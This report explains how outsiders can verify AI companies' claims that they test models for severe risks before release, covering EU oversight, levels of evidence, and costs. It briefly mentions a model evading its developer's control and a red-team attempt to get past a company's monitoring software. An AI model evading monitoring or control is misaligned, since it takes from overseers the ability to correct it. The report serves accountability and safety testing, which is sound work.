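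The European rules give a public authority the most access. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a signatory assesses a model's severe risks before putting it on the market and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming the framework. At least once a year after release, the company must review its adherence to the framework and list any lapses. The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, the binding law on which it is based.

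Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company is exempt if it has shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Because evaluators are few, a company could often use the second exemption in good faith. Evaluators who take part should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

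Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, request access to a model for its own tests, require a company to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with companies the "first tool of choice" and reserves these powers for cases where talks are not enough. Staffing may also limit their use. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

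Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of 3 percent of annual revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that would be $300 million, while a $1 million state penalty would be 0.01 percent of revenue. A state lawsuit could still hurt the company's reputation, and fines for several violations would add up. But a company that compared only the state fine with the profit from an earlier release would probably not delay.

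### Where a company's word is enough

Outside verification is expensive and qualified people are scarce, so checking trivial claims would leave them less time for the important ones. A company's own statement is usually enough in two situations.

An auditor can sometimes rely on a company's own statement, for example when little would go wrong if it were false. California requires each new model's transparency report to list the languages the model supports. An error there would annoy some customers, who would soon complain. For similar reasons, the Pentagon's certification program still lets contractors that hold only basic contract information assess themselves.

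The other case for relying on a company's statement is when outsiders can easily check it, even if the stakes are fairly high. Anyone can find out whether a company has published its framework or whether its channel for reporting flaws accepts a report. A researcher can test whether the company's image generator adds the promised watermark. If the company lies, it risks quick exposure for little gain, so the statement is more believable even before anyone checks.

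Self-attestation is weak evidence, but it is useful alongside stronger evidence. A dated, signed statement gives an auditor a definite claim to test, and it can establish what the company believed if the facts later turn out differently.

A company's own statement is not enough to show that it has tested a model for severe risks, because a mistake could be disastrous and outsiders who use the public version cannot see what the company did before release.

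### Checking one promise: "we test for severe risks before deployment"

A reviewer should first establish what the key terms in the statement mean. In the state laws, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party. A company could therefore let its staff and AI agents use a new model internally for months, test it the day before release, and truthfully say that it tested before deployment. "Severe risks" might include biological weapons but not a model evading its developer's control. "Test" could mean a full investigation or a few hours of asking the model questions.

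A version that someone could prove false would read, "Before outside users or most of our staff get access to a new or substantially modified model, we test that version for each risk named in our framework, and a named official compares the results with thresholds set in advance." If the company won't accept wording like this, the reviewer has already learned that the original statement committed the company to less than it seemed to.

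The reviewer can then ask for proof at each of the five levels.

An auditor can ask for a signed statement about one particular release that gives the model version, the risks tested, the dates and the official who approved the launch. An answer that shows compliance only on paper repeats the promise in general terms ("we conduct robust testing") and would fit any model the company has released.

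When a company supports its statement with a test report, an auditor can ask for the test plan and the full results. The plan should predate the results and say which results would stop or delay the release. It is a bad sign if the plan has no such threshold, or if the report covers only the risks on which the model did well. Even a thorough report can describe tests of a different version of the model from the one customers received.

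To check that the company's record is accurate, the reviewer should ask for the original test logs and compare them with the release records. The version numbers should match, and the tests should have finished before launch. Records of computing use are a helpful second source, because a large test appears in them even if no one writes a report. The reviewer should also interview the people who ran the tests, without their managers present. Warning signs include logs that exist only for releases the company suggested, and further training after the last test with no explanation of why it didn't matter.

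The reviewer should choose which releases to check, and preferably check all of them. Suppose a company made 12 releases in a year and skipped the tests for three. A reviewer who picked three releases at random would have a 38 percent chance of missing all three untested ones.

For a safeguard to work, its tests have to be able to detect a dangerous model, and a bad result has to affect the release. Independent testers can check detection by repeating some of the tests on a version of the model without the usual refusals. They can also secretly train a copy of the model to have a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, then see whether the company's normal tests find it. A METR researcher took a similar approach at Anthropic by trying to get past the company's monitoring software.

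A reviewer can check whether test results affect releases by asking the company for a case in which a result delayed or changed a launch. There may be none because every model was safe enough, so the reviewer could also run a drill in which the officials in charge receive a mock failing result. It is a sign that the company complies only on paper if nobody can say what result would stop a launch, or if the company committed to a launch date before the results came in.

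**A measured effect.** Severe incidents are rare, so counting them would show little about whether testing prevents harm. It is better to count the serious flaws that the tests found before release and those they missed. If the tests found 18 and outsiders later found another six, the tests missed at least a quarter of the serious flaws. A company with only paperwork to show will offer the number of tests it ran or the hours it spent on them. As with the agencies, this level goes beyond compliance, since the company promised only to test.

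Stronger proof should raise a reader's confidence more because a company that skipped the tests would find it harder to produce. Suppose a reader starts out 60 percent confident that a company tested a release. If 99 percent of companies that test say so, but perhaps 80 percent of those that don't would say so too, hearing the claim should raise the reader's confidence only to about 65 percent. If 90 percent of companies that test could produce matching logs, compared with 10 percent of those that don't, seeing the logs would raise the same reader's confidence from 60 to 93 percent. These percentages are invented, but logs would raise confidence more than a claim under any realistic ones.

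Each level also costs more than the one before. The times below are rough estimates for one release.

| Level | Time | What the company must reveal | Who can require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Minutes | Almost nothing | Anyone can ask; state laws require some statements |
| Document | One or two days | Test methods and results, with sensitive details removed | The public gets summaries; the AI Office can demand more |
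| Accurate record | One to three weeks | Logs, version history and computing use | Illinois auditors from 2028; the AI Office |
| Operating safeguard | One to three months | The model without its safeguards, and dangerous test questions | The AI Office, through its power to request model access |
| Measured effect | A year or more | Every known flaw, including ones found after release | Nobody has a clear right to all of it |

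The labor for an outside assessment costs little relative to a large AI company's revenue. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, which would cost about $140,000 at an assumed $5,000 per person-week. That is less than 0.03 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the state laws treat as large. Computing could add a good deal to the cost, but any company with the money to train a frontier model can also afford an assessment.

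Secrecy is harder to deal with. Test questions about biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon, and a stolen copy of a model without safeguards would be dangerous. These risks justify limiting who sees the material and where, as Illinois allows, but not withholding it from every outsider. Commercial secrets need similar protection, though a reviewer can often omit them from the published findings without making the findings weaker. For example, the reviewer could confirm that the version tested was the version released without revealing how the company trained it.

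If a review takes three months and the company releases a new model every two months, the findings will always describe an old model. Instead, the reviewer can examine the testing process in depth once a year and check only the records for each release in between. The company should have to report any major change to its tests, because the yearly findings might no longer apply afterward.

A reader with no inside access can normally examine only the company's documents, but can still describe the evidence accurately: "The company published a test plan and a summary of results for this model. No outsider has confirmed that it tested the released version or that a bad result would have stopped the launch." If the company refused a request for the logs, the reader should add that and the reason it gave.
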